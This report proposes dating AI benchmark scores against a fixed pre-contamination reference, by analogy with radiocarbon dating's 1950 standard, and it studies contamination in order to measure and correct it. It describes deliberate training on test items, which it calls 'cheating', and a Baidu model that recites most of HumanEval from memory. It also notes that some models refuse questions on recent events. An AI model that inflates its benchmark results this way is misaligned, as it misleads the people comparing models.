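# Using a fixed pre-contamination reference for AI benchmarks, on the model of radiocarbon dating's 1950 baseline

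## Benchmark contamination and the idea of a fixed clean reference

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for AI models, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use it as a proxy for an ability they cannot measure directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and uses GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, as its worked example. GSM8K is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The model gives a short answer to each problem and gets credit only if that answer exactly matches the correct one.

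A benchmark item is one question or task with its reference answer or grading code. HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems, has an item about a basket of apples, oranges and mangoes. The model must write a program that takes a phrase such as "5 apples and 6 oranges" and the total number of fruits, and returns the number of mangoes. For that phrase and a total of 19, the correct output is 8. The published question contains the typo "for examble".

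Scores on such items are influential. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes how model comparison has largely moved from the peer-reviewed literature to press releases and company blog posts, where developers highlight selected benchmark results.

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous corpus, much of it from the web. In post-training, developers refine it on smaller, more selective data, such as questions with worked answers, pairs of better and worse replies, and tasks that reward a correct solution. Improvements in ability come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of the International AI Safety Report.

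A model's training cutoff is the date when its training data ends, according to its developer. Outsiders can sometimes see evidence of the cutoff in the model's performance. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless* describes an early case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 easily solved problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, if the contest took place before September 2021, but struggled with newer ones. The researchers who noticed this concluded that GPT-4 had probably trained on a 2021 snapshot of the site.

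### How test questions get into training data

Contamination is the presence of benchmark items, or close derivatives of them, in a model's training data. Much of it happens without bad intent. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers publish a benchmark for others to use, and other people then copy its items into code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets. The next web crawl collects the copies. *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (Sainz, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2024) describes a public database of such cases, which by mid-2024 held 35 reports of evaluation data in C4, a large web-crawl corpus, and 30 in the Pile, a mixed corpus that many early open models used. Volunteers submitted the reports, so the counts reflect where people looked more than how common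 the problem was.

Deleting the original questions from a corpus leaves other sources of contamination in place. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, records of discussions, synthetic data and samples distilled from other models. Distillation means training one model on the output of another, so a new model can learn an answer from a contaminated one even if nobody uses the test file. Synthetic data carries a similar risk. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers now often deliberately generate reworded versions of existing material at scale.

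Post-training data can contain test items too. Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data and found, in the reinforcement-learning portion, exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reported results. The team has since fixed the error, which came to light only because Olmo 3's training data is public.

A developer can also train on a test deliberately. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) compares several ways of exposing a model to a test and labels one of them, fine-tuning directly on the test questions, "cheating". Intent is very hard to establish from outside, though. In November 2026, *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a public model from the Chinese company Baidu, would answer one HumanEval problem and then write out the next ones in order,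 including the fruit basket problem and the misspelling "examble". It reproduced 96% of the benchmark this way. Some copy of the test was almost certainly in the training data, but the output doesn't show whether anyone put it there knowingly.

### Copies, paraphrases and practice

Verbatim copies are the simplest kind of contamination to define and to search for, since software can look for long runs of identical text.

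A paraphrase states the same problem in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training example a "semantic duplicate" if it has the same logical core as a test item, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, one test item from MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python problems, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. The training corpus contained a function that does this with different variable names and a different method. Text-matching filters miss nearly all such duplicates. When the researchers ran several developers' published cleaning procedures on the duplicates they had confirmed, no single procedure removed more than 6.5%. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate in the Olmo 3 data.

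Practice on similar questions can also raise scores, sometimes by a lot. A developer who knows that models will face multiple-choice tests may add multiple-choice exercises to the training data, none of them from any test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" and regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They compared 56 models from before and after November 2023 and found that, for equal amounts of pretraining computation, the newer ones scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The newer models' lead disappeared after the researchers gave every model the same amount of practice.

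The same pattern has since appeared in newer models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compared one mathematics model with versions that various groups had fine-tuned for reasoning. The fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27 points above the original. After Wang and Heckel briefly trained all the models, including the original, on the task being tested, the average gap nearly disappeared. A version that had learned from a stronger model's output kept its lead, so not every gain from fine-tuning comes from familiarity with the format.

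The 2024 taxonomy does not count practice as contamination. *When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) does count it when the practice questions come from the same distribution as the test, and calls it "domain-level" contamination. The narrower definition, which excludes practice, works better for a dated reference because one can check whether a model's training data ends before a benchmark item was published, but a style of question has no publication date. Under this definition, practice raises scores without being contamination, so removing its effect requires a separate adjustment, such as equal practice for all models.

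A model can find the answer to a test item without seeing a copy of the item. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private medical benchmark built from published case reports. The questions stay secret, but the reports are in ordinary web crawls. A forecasting question has a similar weakness if the event happened before the model's training cutoff, and an AI agent with web access may look up the answer during the test. Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping a test private prevents only leaks of the items themselves. A clean reference model therefore needs training data that ends before the benchmark's source material existed, which can be long before the benchmark was made.

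### What a score contains

Exposure is the share of a benchmark's items that a given model met in training. The clean score is the score the same model would have had without that exposure, and inflation is the difference between the observed score and the clean one. Hence

**observed score = clean score + inflation**

The equation is true by definition, but it is hard to use because only the left-hand side can be observed. Angulo and colleagues compare this to two students who both get 92% in an exam, one by working through the questions and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand, so their marks alone can't be used to tell them apart. If a model has seen some of the benchmark items, its clean score can't be observed directly, because no unexposed version of that model exists.

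Experimenters can build something close to a fixed clean reference on a small scale. Chai and colleagues made two versions of a pretrained Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one on general instructions and the other on the same number of examples with some MMLU items mixed in, each repeated three times. The clean version scored 57.6% on those items and the contaminated version 92.1%, an inflation of 34.5 points. Rewording the questions barely reduced the gap, with scores of 56.5% and 90.1% on paraphrases of the leaked items.

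The contaminated version also scored higher on MMLU questions that neither version had seen in fine-tuning, at 66.9% against 54.9%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the scores were 92.8% against 45.2%. Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. These gains on unseen items count as inflation because they come from exposure to the other items. An evaluator who removes the leaked items may therefore still get an inflated score on the rest.

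Exposure alone does not determine inflation, even in the simplest case. Suppose a model has seen a share *e* of the items, gets all of those right, and gains nothing on the rest. If its clean score is *c*, and the exposed items are as hard as the rest on average, then inflation is *e*(1 − *c*). With half the items exposed, a model with a clean score of 80% gains 10 points, while a model with a clean score of 40% gains 30. Real cases are more complicated, and inflation can even be negative. One set of heavily reworked ZebraLogic puzzles lowered Olmo 3's accuracy by more than 8 points.

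The decomposition matters most when someone compares an older model with a newer one. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

**observed gain = change in clean score + change in inflation**

Suppose an older model scores 70, including 2 points of inflation, and a newer model scores 82, including 9. The apparent gain is 12 points, but the real gain is 5. If both scores were inflated equally, the inflation would cancel and the comparison would be sound, even though each score was wrong. There is little reason to expect this, because the questions have had time to spread between the two training cutoffs. The newer model will usually have had more chances to be trained on them, so the error will tend to make progress look faster than it is. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes the result as a divergence between the rate of apparent progress on the benchmark and the rate of progress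 on the underlying skill. It adds that easy items are more likely to leak verbatim than hard ones, which specialists tend to write under tighter control. If so, the hardest questions in an old benchmark are the most trustworthy.

### What could stay fixed

Continually writing new questions deals with old leaks, but as Al-Lawati and colleagues note, a constantly changing test makes it hard to keep a consistent baseline for measuring progress. A model that scores 60% on this year's questions may be better or worse than one that scored 65% on last year's. Keeping the whole test private preserves the baseline but makes results harder for outsiders to verify.

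Radiocarbon dating faced a similar problem when fossil fuels and nuclear tests changed the level of carbon-14 in the air. The field kept a fixed reference level tied to the year 1950. Perhaps AI benchmarks can likewise report later scores relative to something fixed before contamination began.

No published programme appears to have made this comparison. The idea still needs testing and has no established method behind it. One reason to doubt it is that anyone can sample the air, whereas each AI model has its own training data, which most developers do not disclose.

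There are at least three candidates for the thing to freeze.

| What to freeze | Form it would take | What it would hold constant |
|---|---|---|
| The questions | A sealed set: items written together with a public benchmark but never published | The content and difficulty of the test |
| A set of models | Reference models, whose training data ends before the benchmark and its source material existed | A set of unexposed scores to compare later scores with |
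| The training text | A corpus that ends at a chosen date, for training new models | What a model could have read, whatever the method of training |

A sealed set can be given to any later model and, as long as it stays sealed, comes closest to measuring that model's clean score. Reference models show how hard each question is for a model that has not been exposed to it, but they cannot by themselves show what a later, exposed model would have scored without that exposure. A frozen corpus would let researchers try out new training methods with no risk of exposure to later questions. An extreme version is the vintage model, a language model trained only on text from before a chosen historical date. The drawback of a frozen corpus is that it produces a different model from the one a company is selling, whose score is in dispute.

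## How radiocarbon dating keeps a 1950 reference after the air changed

Radiocarbon dating estimates the age of once-living material from the carbon-14 left in it. Laboratories compare every sample with the same reference level of carbon-14, although the level in the air has since risen far above it and recently dipped slightly below it. They can do this because the reference is a number defined relative to a stock of physical material. Researchers keep the history of the air as a separate record, which they can revise without changing the reference.

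### From cosmic rays to an age

Carbon-14 is a rare, radioactive form of carbon. Cosmic rays striking the upper atmosphere release neutrons, and a neutron that hits a nitrogen atom can turn it into carbon-14. The carbon-14 soon combines with oxygen to form carbon dioxide, which spreads through the air. Plants absorb it and animals eat the plants, so living things on land carry close to the same proportion of carbon-14 as the air, about one carbon atom in a trillion. An organism stops taking in carbon when it dies, and from then on its carbon-14 decays without being replaced.

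Willard Libby, the American chemist who devised the method, predicted the carbon-14 level before anyone had measured it. Currie (2004), in *The Remarkable Metrological History of Radiocarbon Dating [II]*, retraces his estimate. Cosmic rays produce about 2 neutrons per second for each square centimetre of the Earth's surface, and nearly all of them form carbon-14. If production and decay balance, about 120 carbon-14 atoms must decay each minute over that area. The carbon circulating between air, sea and living things amounts to about 8.5 grams per square centimetre, so each gram of it should undergo about 14 decays a minute. Libby's student E. C. Anderson later measured 15.3 ± 0.5 and found no significant difference from place to place.

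To date a sample, a laboratory first calculates its fraction modern, or F14C, which is the sample's carbon-14 level divided by the agreed reference level and corrected for isotopic fractionation. Plants absorb light carbon slightly more readily than heavy carbon, and some kinds of plant do so more than others, so two plants in the same air can end up with different amounts of carbon-14. The laboratory measures the size of this effect using the stable isotope carbon-13, then adjusts the carbon-14 figure by about twice as much. Older papers used "fraction modern" both with and without this correction. *Reporting and Calibration of Post-Bomb 14C Data* (Reimer, Brown and Reimer, 2004) proposed the symbol F14C to end the confusion.

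Radioactive decay is exponential. A sample that started at the reference level has F14C = e^(−t/8033) after *t* years, where 8,033 years is the average lifetime of a carbon-14 atom. Solving for the age gives

**t = −8033 ln(F14C)**

If half the carbon-14 is left, F14C is 0.5. The natural logarithm of 0.5 is −0.693, so the age is about 5,568 years, which is one half-life. A sample with a quarter left is twice as old.

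A radiocarbon result does not depend on when the laboratory measures the sample. The laboratory compares the sample with a standard that also contains carbon-14, and both lose it at the same rate, so their ratio stays the same. The reference level is fixed at the standard's activity in 1950. By 1977 the physical standard's activity had fallen about 0.3% below that level, according to *Reporting of 14C Data* (Stuiver and Polach, 1977), which set the field's reporting rules. It is now about 0.9% below.

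Some of the frozen conventions are known to be wrong. Physicists have since put the half-life nearer 5,730 years, about 3% longer than Libby's figure, but Stuiver and Polach's rules keep 5,568. The rules also assume that the air's carbon-14 level was constant throughout the past. The result is a "conventional radiocarbon age", which laboratories convert to a calendar date in a separate step, by comparing it with tree rings of known age. If laboratories had changed the half-life instead, new ages would have been on a different scale from those already published.

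Libby's tests gave no reason to doubt that the level of radiocarbon in the air had stayed constant. Tree rings and Egyptian objects of known age fitted the decay curve over nearly 5,000 years, but with measurement errors of 1% to 5%. When better counters brought the error down towards 0.2%, tree rings revealed departures of up to about 10%, which researchers attribute mainly to changes in the Earth's magnetic field. The level had therefore drifted long before industry, and the reference level is one that laboratories agreed to use, not a constant of nature. Currie concludes that a successful validation shows agreement only within the errors of the measurements.

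Stuiver and Polach also keep other corrections separate from the conventional age. Sea shells, for example, take their carbon from water that contains less carbon-14 than the air, so they look too old. A laboratory should report the conventional age without adjustment and give the corrected age separately, with the size and source of the correction. If someone later improves the correction, the original figure is still usable.

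### An 1890 level in a stock of oxalic acid

Radiocarbon dating takes its reference level from tree rings that grew in 1890. Currie, Benner and colleagues (2002), in *A Critical Evaluation of Interlaboratory Data on Total, Elemental, and Isotopic Carbon*, describe the aim as a level that reflected the living world before fossil carbon diluted its carbon-14 and before nuclear tests added more. By 1958, when laboratories used such rings to calibrate the new standard, the wood had lost about 0.8% of its carbon-14 to decay, so they corrected for that loss. The reference level is therefore a reconstruction, since nobody measured the air's carbon-14 in 1890.

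Laboratories also needed a shared reference material. If each had prepared its own "modern" sample, their zero points would have differed slightly, and so would their dates for the same object. The radiocarbon community settled on oxalic acid, a simple organic compound, and the US National Bureau of Standards agreed to store and distribute it.

Accounts of the first batch give slightly different dates. *4990c Supplemental Information*, a history by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the bureau's successor, records that Pfizer made 1,000 pounds of the acid by fermenting beet sugar from the 1957 harvests. *Measurements of the Oxalic Acid II/Oxalic Acid I Ratio*, by Schneider, McNichol and colleagues, dates its preparation to 1958. Both can be right if Pfizer made the acid the year after the harvest. The harvest date is the one that matters, because the beets stopped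 taking in carbon then.

The crop year helps to explain why the acid's carbon-14 activity was about 5% higher than that of the 1890 wood. Nuclear tests began to raise the carbon-14 level of the air in 1955, according to *Atmospheric Radiocarbon for the Period 1950–2019* (Hua, Turnbull and colleagues, 2021), so the beets of 1957 grew in air that already contained bomb carbon. The field kept the acid and corrected for the known excess by defining "modern" as 0.95 times the acid's activity in 1950. The first batch has an agreed absolute activity of 14.27 decays per minute per gram of carbon, and 95% of that is 13.56, which fits the published estimate of 13.53 ± 0.07 that Currie cites for modern carbon.

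The first batch eventually ran low. Its successor came from French beet molasses of the 1977 harvests, when the living world had about 1.35 times the reference level of carbon-14. *New 14C Reference Materials with Activities of 15 and 50 pMC* lists the two acids at 103.98% and 134.06% of modern carbon. (The first figure is nearer 4% than 5% because the acid's own definition uses a different carbon-13 baseline from the one for samples. Putting the acid through the sample formula gives 1.0398.)

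The replacement worked because laboratories could measure both the old and new batches. According to *New National Bureau of Standards Contemporary Carbon-14 Standards*, the bureau arranged to send half-pound samples of the two acids to leading laboratories, 16 of which offered to measure them. *An International Reference Material for Radiocarbon Dating* describes the aim as a reliable ratio between the activities of the two acids. Each laboratory received one sample of the old acid and two of the new. In combining the results, the bureau at first gave each laboratory's average equal weight, but participants at a radiocarbon conference seemed to prefer a weighted average.

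In July 1983, the new acid replaced the old one, which had nearly run out. A laboratory without the wood or the old acid can still express a result relative to the 1890 level using the new acid, the measured ratio between the two acids, and the factor of 0.95.

### What the year 1950 does

Radiocarbon ages are given in years before 1950 and labelled BP, for "before present". The air of 1950 was not natural, though a popular account calls that year the last one of natural air before the bomb tests. The same account says BP might as well stand for "Before Physics", which is a later reading of the initials.

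Graven, Keeling and Rogelj (2020), in *Changes to Carbon Isotopes in Atmospheric CO2 Over the Industrial Era*, estimate that fossil fuel emissions lowered the air's carbon-14 ratio by about 20 parts per thousand, or 2%, between 1850 and 1950. A twig that grew in 1950 would therefore have given an age of roughly 160 years when it was new. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, overlooks this decline in *Northern Hemisphere Atmospheric Radiocarbon Levels 1940 to 2003 A.D* (2012), which uses an F14C of 1.0 to represent the actual air of 1950. Its own figure for 1940 is 0.98, and bomb tests did not start to raise the level until 1955, so the air can hardly have reached 1.0 by 1950.

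Stuiver and Polach recount that 1958 was first proposed as the base year because the calibration comparing wood and acid took place then. Using 1950 became customary later. That year is convenient because it comes just after the first published radiocarbon dates, which appeared in December 1949, and before large-scale atmospheric nuclear testing.

The year 1950 therefore serves a bookkeeping role, as the zero of the age scale and the date to which laboratories correct the standard for decay. Moving the zero to 1960 would add ten years to every age without changing the clean carbon-14 level. A benchmark's reference epoch can likewise have a convenient round date, but the claim that it represents a clean state needs its own evidence. In radiocarbon dating, that evidence came from material six decades older than 1950.

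### Fossil carbon and bomb carbon

Fossil fuels are millions of years old, so their carbon-14 has decayed. Burning them adds carbon dioxide without carbon-14 to the air, which dilutes the carbon-14 already there. Hans Suess reported this dilution from tree rings in 1955, and it is now called the Suess effect.

Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, by contrast, raised the level of carbon-14. They released neutrons that turned nitrogen into carbon-14, by the same reaction that cosmic rays cause. By the mid-1960s the level had nearly doubled, a rise known as the bomb pulse. The level then fell quickly as the oceans, plants and soils absorbed the excess.

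Putting the National Institute of Justice's figures into the age formula shows what each disturbance does to a date.

| Year | F14C of northern air | Age from the formula | Why the age is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 0.98 | about 160 years | Dilution by fossil carbon looks like decay |
| 1963 | 1.83 | about −4,850 years | Bomb carbon puts the sample thousands of years in the future |
| 2003 | 1.07 | about −540 years | The air also passed through 1.07 on the way up, between 1955 and 1963 |

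The F14C values in the table are sound measurements, but converting them to years is valid only if the sample started at the reference level and has since changed only by decay. Reimer and colleagues accept that negative ages work mathematically but call them "philosophically objectionable", because the decay of carbon-14 is unrelated to when a post-bomb sample formed. They recommend reporting F14C for such samples instead. Stuiver and Polach had already advised caution near the zero point. Under their rules, a laboratory can report an age of less than 200 years as "modern" and a sample above the reference level as greater than modern.

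Burning fossil fuels lowers the proportion of radiocarbon in the air, while the bomb tests raised it, so each effect partly hides the other. Graven, Keeling and Rogelj separated them with a simple model of the carbon cycle. In the model without bomb tests, the radiocarbon level fell to 130 parts per thousand below the reference by 2015, enough to make new growth look about 1,100 years old. Without fossil fuels, the 2015 level would have been about 150 parts per thousand higher than it was. The actual level that year was only about 15 parts per thousand above the reference, so a single measurement would have given little indication of how large the two effects were.

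### A measured curve for recent samples

The age formula fails for anything that grew after the mid-1950s, so laboratories date recent samples by measuring their F14C and looking up when the air had that value. This requires a year-by-year record of atmospheric F14C that is independent of the sample.

Hua and colleagues compiled such a record for 1950 to 2019 from air samples and 22 sets of tree rings. They divide the world into five zones, three in the northern hemisphere and two in the southern, and give monthly values for each. The zones matter because most of the tests took place in the north, and the pulse reached the south later. At its height, levels were highest in the far north and lowest in most of the southern hemisphere. The air then mixed, and from 1973 onwards the values are nearly the same throughout each hemisphere. With the right zone, the curve can date recent plant material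 to within one to a few years, far more precisely than ordinary radiocarbon dating.

The compilers used only sites with clean air, away from heavy fossil fuel emissions and nuclear plants. They dropped four tree-ring sets that an earlier version had included, three because the wood's chemical cleaning was inadequate and a fourth, from Kiel in Germany, because it also lacked documentation for the dating of its rings. They included a cedar from near the Fukushima nuclear plant, but used only the rings that grew before the 2011 accident.

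Hua and colleagues also examined air samples taken from 1963 to 1968 at China Lake, California, which often had higher radiocarbon levels than others from similar latitudes. They conclude that the jet stream was bringing radiocarbon-rich air down from the north in the cold months. The Nevada bomb test site was nearby, but the timing of the readings counts against local fallout. The last atmospheric tests in Nevada were in 1962, yet the two earliest readings from 1963 were normal, while those from the winters and springs of 1964 and 1965 were high.

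Even with a good curve, one measurement can match more than one date. A sample with an F14C of 1.07 may date from the late 1950s or from about 2003, and only other evidence can show which. The method also requires that the sample took in all its carbon from the air at one time and was not contaminated later.

### The air returns to the reference level

Since the 1990s the air's carbon-14 ratio has fallen by about 5 parts per thousand a year, and fossil fuels are now the main cause. In 2015 Graven forecast in *Impact of fossil fuel emissions on atmospheric radiocarbon* that the ratio would drop below the pre-industrial level by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2019.

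Radiocarbon in the northern hemisphere's air fell below its pre-industrial level in 2021. *14C Trends* (Graven, Keeling and Xu, 2022) presents measurements from La Jolla in California, Mauna Loa in Hawaii, Samoa and the South Pole. Several of the readings from the two northern sites were below the pre-industrial level, while the southern hemisphere had not yet crossed it, according to *Radiocarbon in retrograde* (Current Archaeology, 2022). *Radiocarbon's Blast from the Past*, in the American Geophysical Union's magazine Eos, describes the same event as a fall below pre-bomb values. The pre-bomb level is lower than the pre-industrial one, because the air's radiocarbon level had already fallen by about 20 parts per thousand by 1950. At the recent rate of decline, that difference is about four years.

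Measurements from the Swiss Alps agree closely. *Tree ring width and isotope ratios*, a study of urban pines in Italy, calculates an average F14C of 1.0006 for the summers of 2018 to 2022 at the Jungfraujoch research station. The age formula converts that to a radiocarbon age of minus 5 years.

The F14C scale is unaffected by the crossing, since 0.99 is as meaningful a value as 1.01, but investigators lose a convenient check. For decades, a value above 1 was good evidence that ivory, wine or human remains dated from after the bomb tests began. New material can now have the same value as material from before 1890. Graven forecasts that if emissions stay high, fresh growth in 2050 will look about 1,000 years old, so a new cotton shirt could match a medieval one. By 2100, the apparent age would exceed 2,000 years. If emissions fall quickly, the level settles about 15 parts per thousand below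 the reference, and the curve becomes too flat to tell one recent year from the next. According to Eos, there are two partial remedies. Carbon-13 can help show whether a sample is older or younger than the Industrial Revolution, and caesium-137, another product of the bomb tests, can identify material from after 1963.

The air measured 1.0 in 2021 because the effects of its bomb carbon and its large amount of fossil carbon happened to cancel, not because it had returned to its original state. Similarly, a model that has seen some of a benchmark's questions may get exactly the score an evaluator expected from a clean model, because it is weaker than expected on the rest. A score that matches the reference is therefore poor evidence that a model is clean.

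### Conditions for a fixed reference

Radiocarbon dating could keep its 1950 reference partly because decay, fossil carbon and bomb carbon all change the same quantity, the ratio of carbon-14 to stable carbon, which a laboratory can measure in any sample. Fractionation changes this ratio too, but carbon-13 provides an independent measure of how much. A benchmark score mixes ability with practice and exposure, and there is no similar independent measure for separating them.

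The air also mixes quickly. The lower atmospheres of the two hemispheres exchange air in about a year, so measurements from a few dozen well-chosen sites can represent the whole planet, and five zones were enough even at the height of the bomb pulse. The comparison is probably weakest here, because training data does not mix this way. Two models with the same training cutoff may have been trained on very different shares of a benchmark, depending on what their developers collected and filtered. A curve of average exposure against date might therefore be badly wrong for any particular model.

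Keeping a fixed reference also requires a continuous record that does not depend on the samples being tested. Direct measurements of the air go back to the 1950s, and annual tree rings cover earlier years. The record still has to be maintained. *Making the case for an International Decade of Radiocarbon* (Eglinton, Graven and colleagues, 2023) reports that individual researchers have largely kept the global measurements going on insecure and intermittent funding, with sparse coverage in the tropics and the southern hemisphere. For AI models, the nearest equivalent would be an archive of each model's training data, which an outsider cannot reconstruct from the model the way one can reconstruct the air of 1890 from wood.

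Finally, the standards have a known relation to the clean state, so they did not have to be clean themselves. The second oxalic acid contains about a third more carbon-14 than the reference level, but it works as a standard because laboratories measured it against the first while they still had both. Benchmark makers can meet this condition more easily than the other conditions, because they can give old and new questions to the same models while both sets are still secret.

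## Choosing the date, and checking whether scores change at it

Radiocarbon laboratories could agree on one reference level for the whole world because land plants everywhere draw their carbon from the same well-mixed air. Anyone choosing a reference date for AI benchmarks must first ask whether one date could serve them all. People have already proposed the end of 2022 as a dividing line for a related purpose.

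### Late 2022 and the comparison with steel

Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, so steel made since the first nuclear explosions carries traces of radioactive fallout. Builders of very sensitive radiation detectors therefore look for "low-background" steel from before 1945, often from old ships. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a week people were comparing older text to this steel. Rajiv Pant's *The New Pre-Nuclear Steel* mentions a post of 5 December 2022 in which the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald suggested that future AI might need training data from before 2022. John Graham-Cumming, a former chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare, helped popularise the idea. His online list of archives of pre-ChatGPT material drew press attention in 2025.

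The comparison with radiocarbon dating concerns AI-written text, which began to spread in bulk after ChatGPT appeared, but test questions were in training data well before that. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers flagged over 90% of the examples in some benchmarks as contaminated when they evaluated GPT-3 in 2020. A flag doesn't prove that a question leaked with its answer, since the matching text may be a passage that the question quotes. Still, a corpus that ends the day before ChatGPT's release could contain any question that was public in 2020.

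A global date in 2022 would also be earlier than necessary for newer benchmarks. If researchers write a test in 2025 from material that first appeared that year, the test can't have contaminated a model whose training data ends in 2024, even if that data contains a lot of AI-written text. The 2022 date would exclude this model even though the model would be a good reference.

Pant lists several ways the comparison with steel fails, and one matters for benchmarks. New steel is exposed to today's air, but people still write original text. Similarly, a question that someone writes tomorrow and keeps private won't be in the training data of any model that exists today. The steel problem has also eased, because fallout has faded so far that new steel is clean enough for most instruments, while nothing comparable removes old test questions from the web.

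Each benchmark therefore needs its own date.

### Dating the source as well as the test

The reference epoch must come before the benchmark's release and also, though this is easy to overlook, before the publication of the material its items are based on.

Suppose researchers release a coding benchmark in 2024, built from bug reports on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each item gives a model some software with a bug to fix. If one of the bugs was reported and fixed in 2019, the report, the discussion and the correct code have all been public since then. A model whose training data ends in 2022 may well have been trained on the answer, even though the benchmark didn't exist yet. An evaluator who went by the release date would wrongly accept that model as uncontaminated.

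The rule applies most naturally to single items. An item's date is the date its source came out or the date the benchmark came out, whichever is earlier. The whole benchmark takes the date of its earliest item, so one old item can make the date too early to be useful. If 499 bugs date from 2023 and one from 2012, the strict date for the benchmark is 2012, when there were no language models worth using as a reference. Dropping that one item moves the date forward by eleven years. It would help if benchmark makers published a source date with every item, so that others could later decide which items to drop.

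The rule also needs a limit on what counts as a source. A long-division question depends on a centuries-old method, and a model that had never been trained on the method couldn't answer it. "Source" therefore has to mean a document that contains the answer to the item itself or to one very close to it. Even this definition may be too strict to be useful for common exercises. Programmers had published functions that flatten nested lists long before anyone put the task into MBPP, so there is probably no date at which a model could write good Python without having seen answers to such a test. A dated reference suits items that depend on one particular event, paper or repair.

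### Why a stated training cutoff can mislead

Once an item has a date, the evaluator needs to know whether a model's training data comes from before or after that date. The evaluator can start with the developer's stated cutoff, which gives the data's end date but little information about how the data is spread over time.

A web crawl from 2024 consists largely of pages from earlier years. It usually contains less about events from the month before the crawl than about events from 2020, which people have had years to write about. Models therefore tend to know less about events close to their training cutoff. The same should be true of test questions, since copies of a benchmark accumulate for months after its release. A benchmark released four weeks before a model's cutoff may barely appear in the training data.

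Cheng and colleagues measured this effect in *Dated Data* (2024), an early study of the problem. They used perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a text a high probability. They gave the model several dated versions of the same document, such as monthly snapshots of a Wikipedia page, and looked for the version with the lowest perplexity. The date of that version suggests an "effective cutoff" for that kind of material. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method revealed large mismatches in time, with two causes. The web crawls of Common Crawl, which many developers use, contained a lot of outdated content, and deduplication, the step that removes repeated documents, had partly failed. If slightly different copies of an old page survive that step, they can outnumber the current version. A model can therefore seem older than the newest document in its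 training data, much as sea shells give radiocarbon ages that are too old.

The perplexity method requires access to a model's internal probabilities, which restricts it to open models. It also can't give a single date for a model trained in several phases. A developer may pretrain on one body of text, continue later on a smaller and more recent one, and then add post-training data from another period, so one stated date can't describe all the training data.

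### Estimating cutoffs from the news

LLMLagBench works on closed models too, because it needs only their answers. Pęzik and colleagues collected about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and had a language model draft some 8,400 questions from them. They kept 1,713 that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, about seven a week, such as who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They discarded questions with predictable answers, such as the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

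The same language model then scores each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one. Two human annotators checked 500 questions, and their agreement with the automatic scores was 0.81 and 0.83, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. An algorithm then searches the dated scores for points where the average shifts abruptly. The number of shifts isn't set in advance, so the algorithm can find more than one boundary in the same model.

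Pęzik and colleagues also keep an online leaderboard, which gives these dates for some well-known models of 2025:

| Model | Cutoff according to the developer | Boundaries found in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | December 2024 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | June and October 2024 |
| Llama 4 Scout | August 2024 | January 2023 and March 2024 |
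| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March and June 2024 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | August 2022 and January 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | August 2023 |

For the first three models, the stated cutoff is close to a boundary in the scores. For the other four, even the last boundary comes five to eleven months before the stated cutoff. Asking the models for their cutoffs doesn't help, since gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021 as its own.

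Monthly scores fall at different rates for different models. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.57 on events of November 2024 and 0.14 on those of January 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 declined more slowly, from 1.50 for December 2024 to 1.09, 0.62 and 0.21 in the next three months, and reached zero in June 2025. A gradual decline like this would be expected if the training data covers the last months before a cutoff thinly, and it means there is no single correct cutoff date to record.

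Some of the boundaries may not mark the end of a model's training data. Developers often train models to decline questions about recent events, and a refusal scores zero even if the model knows the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 99% of the questions about events after its last boundary, June 2024, so that may be the date from which it declines to answer, and its training data may run later. Guessing, by contrast, can raise scores on events the model knows nothing about. One question asks which of two tennis players won a semi-final, which a coin toss would get right half the time. A version of a Mistral model that answered freely got full marks on 20 of 252 questions about events after its cutoff.

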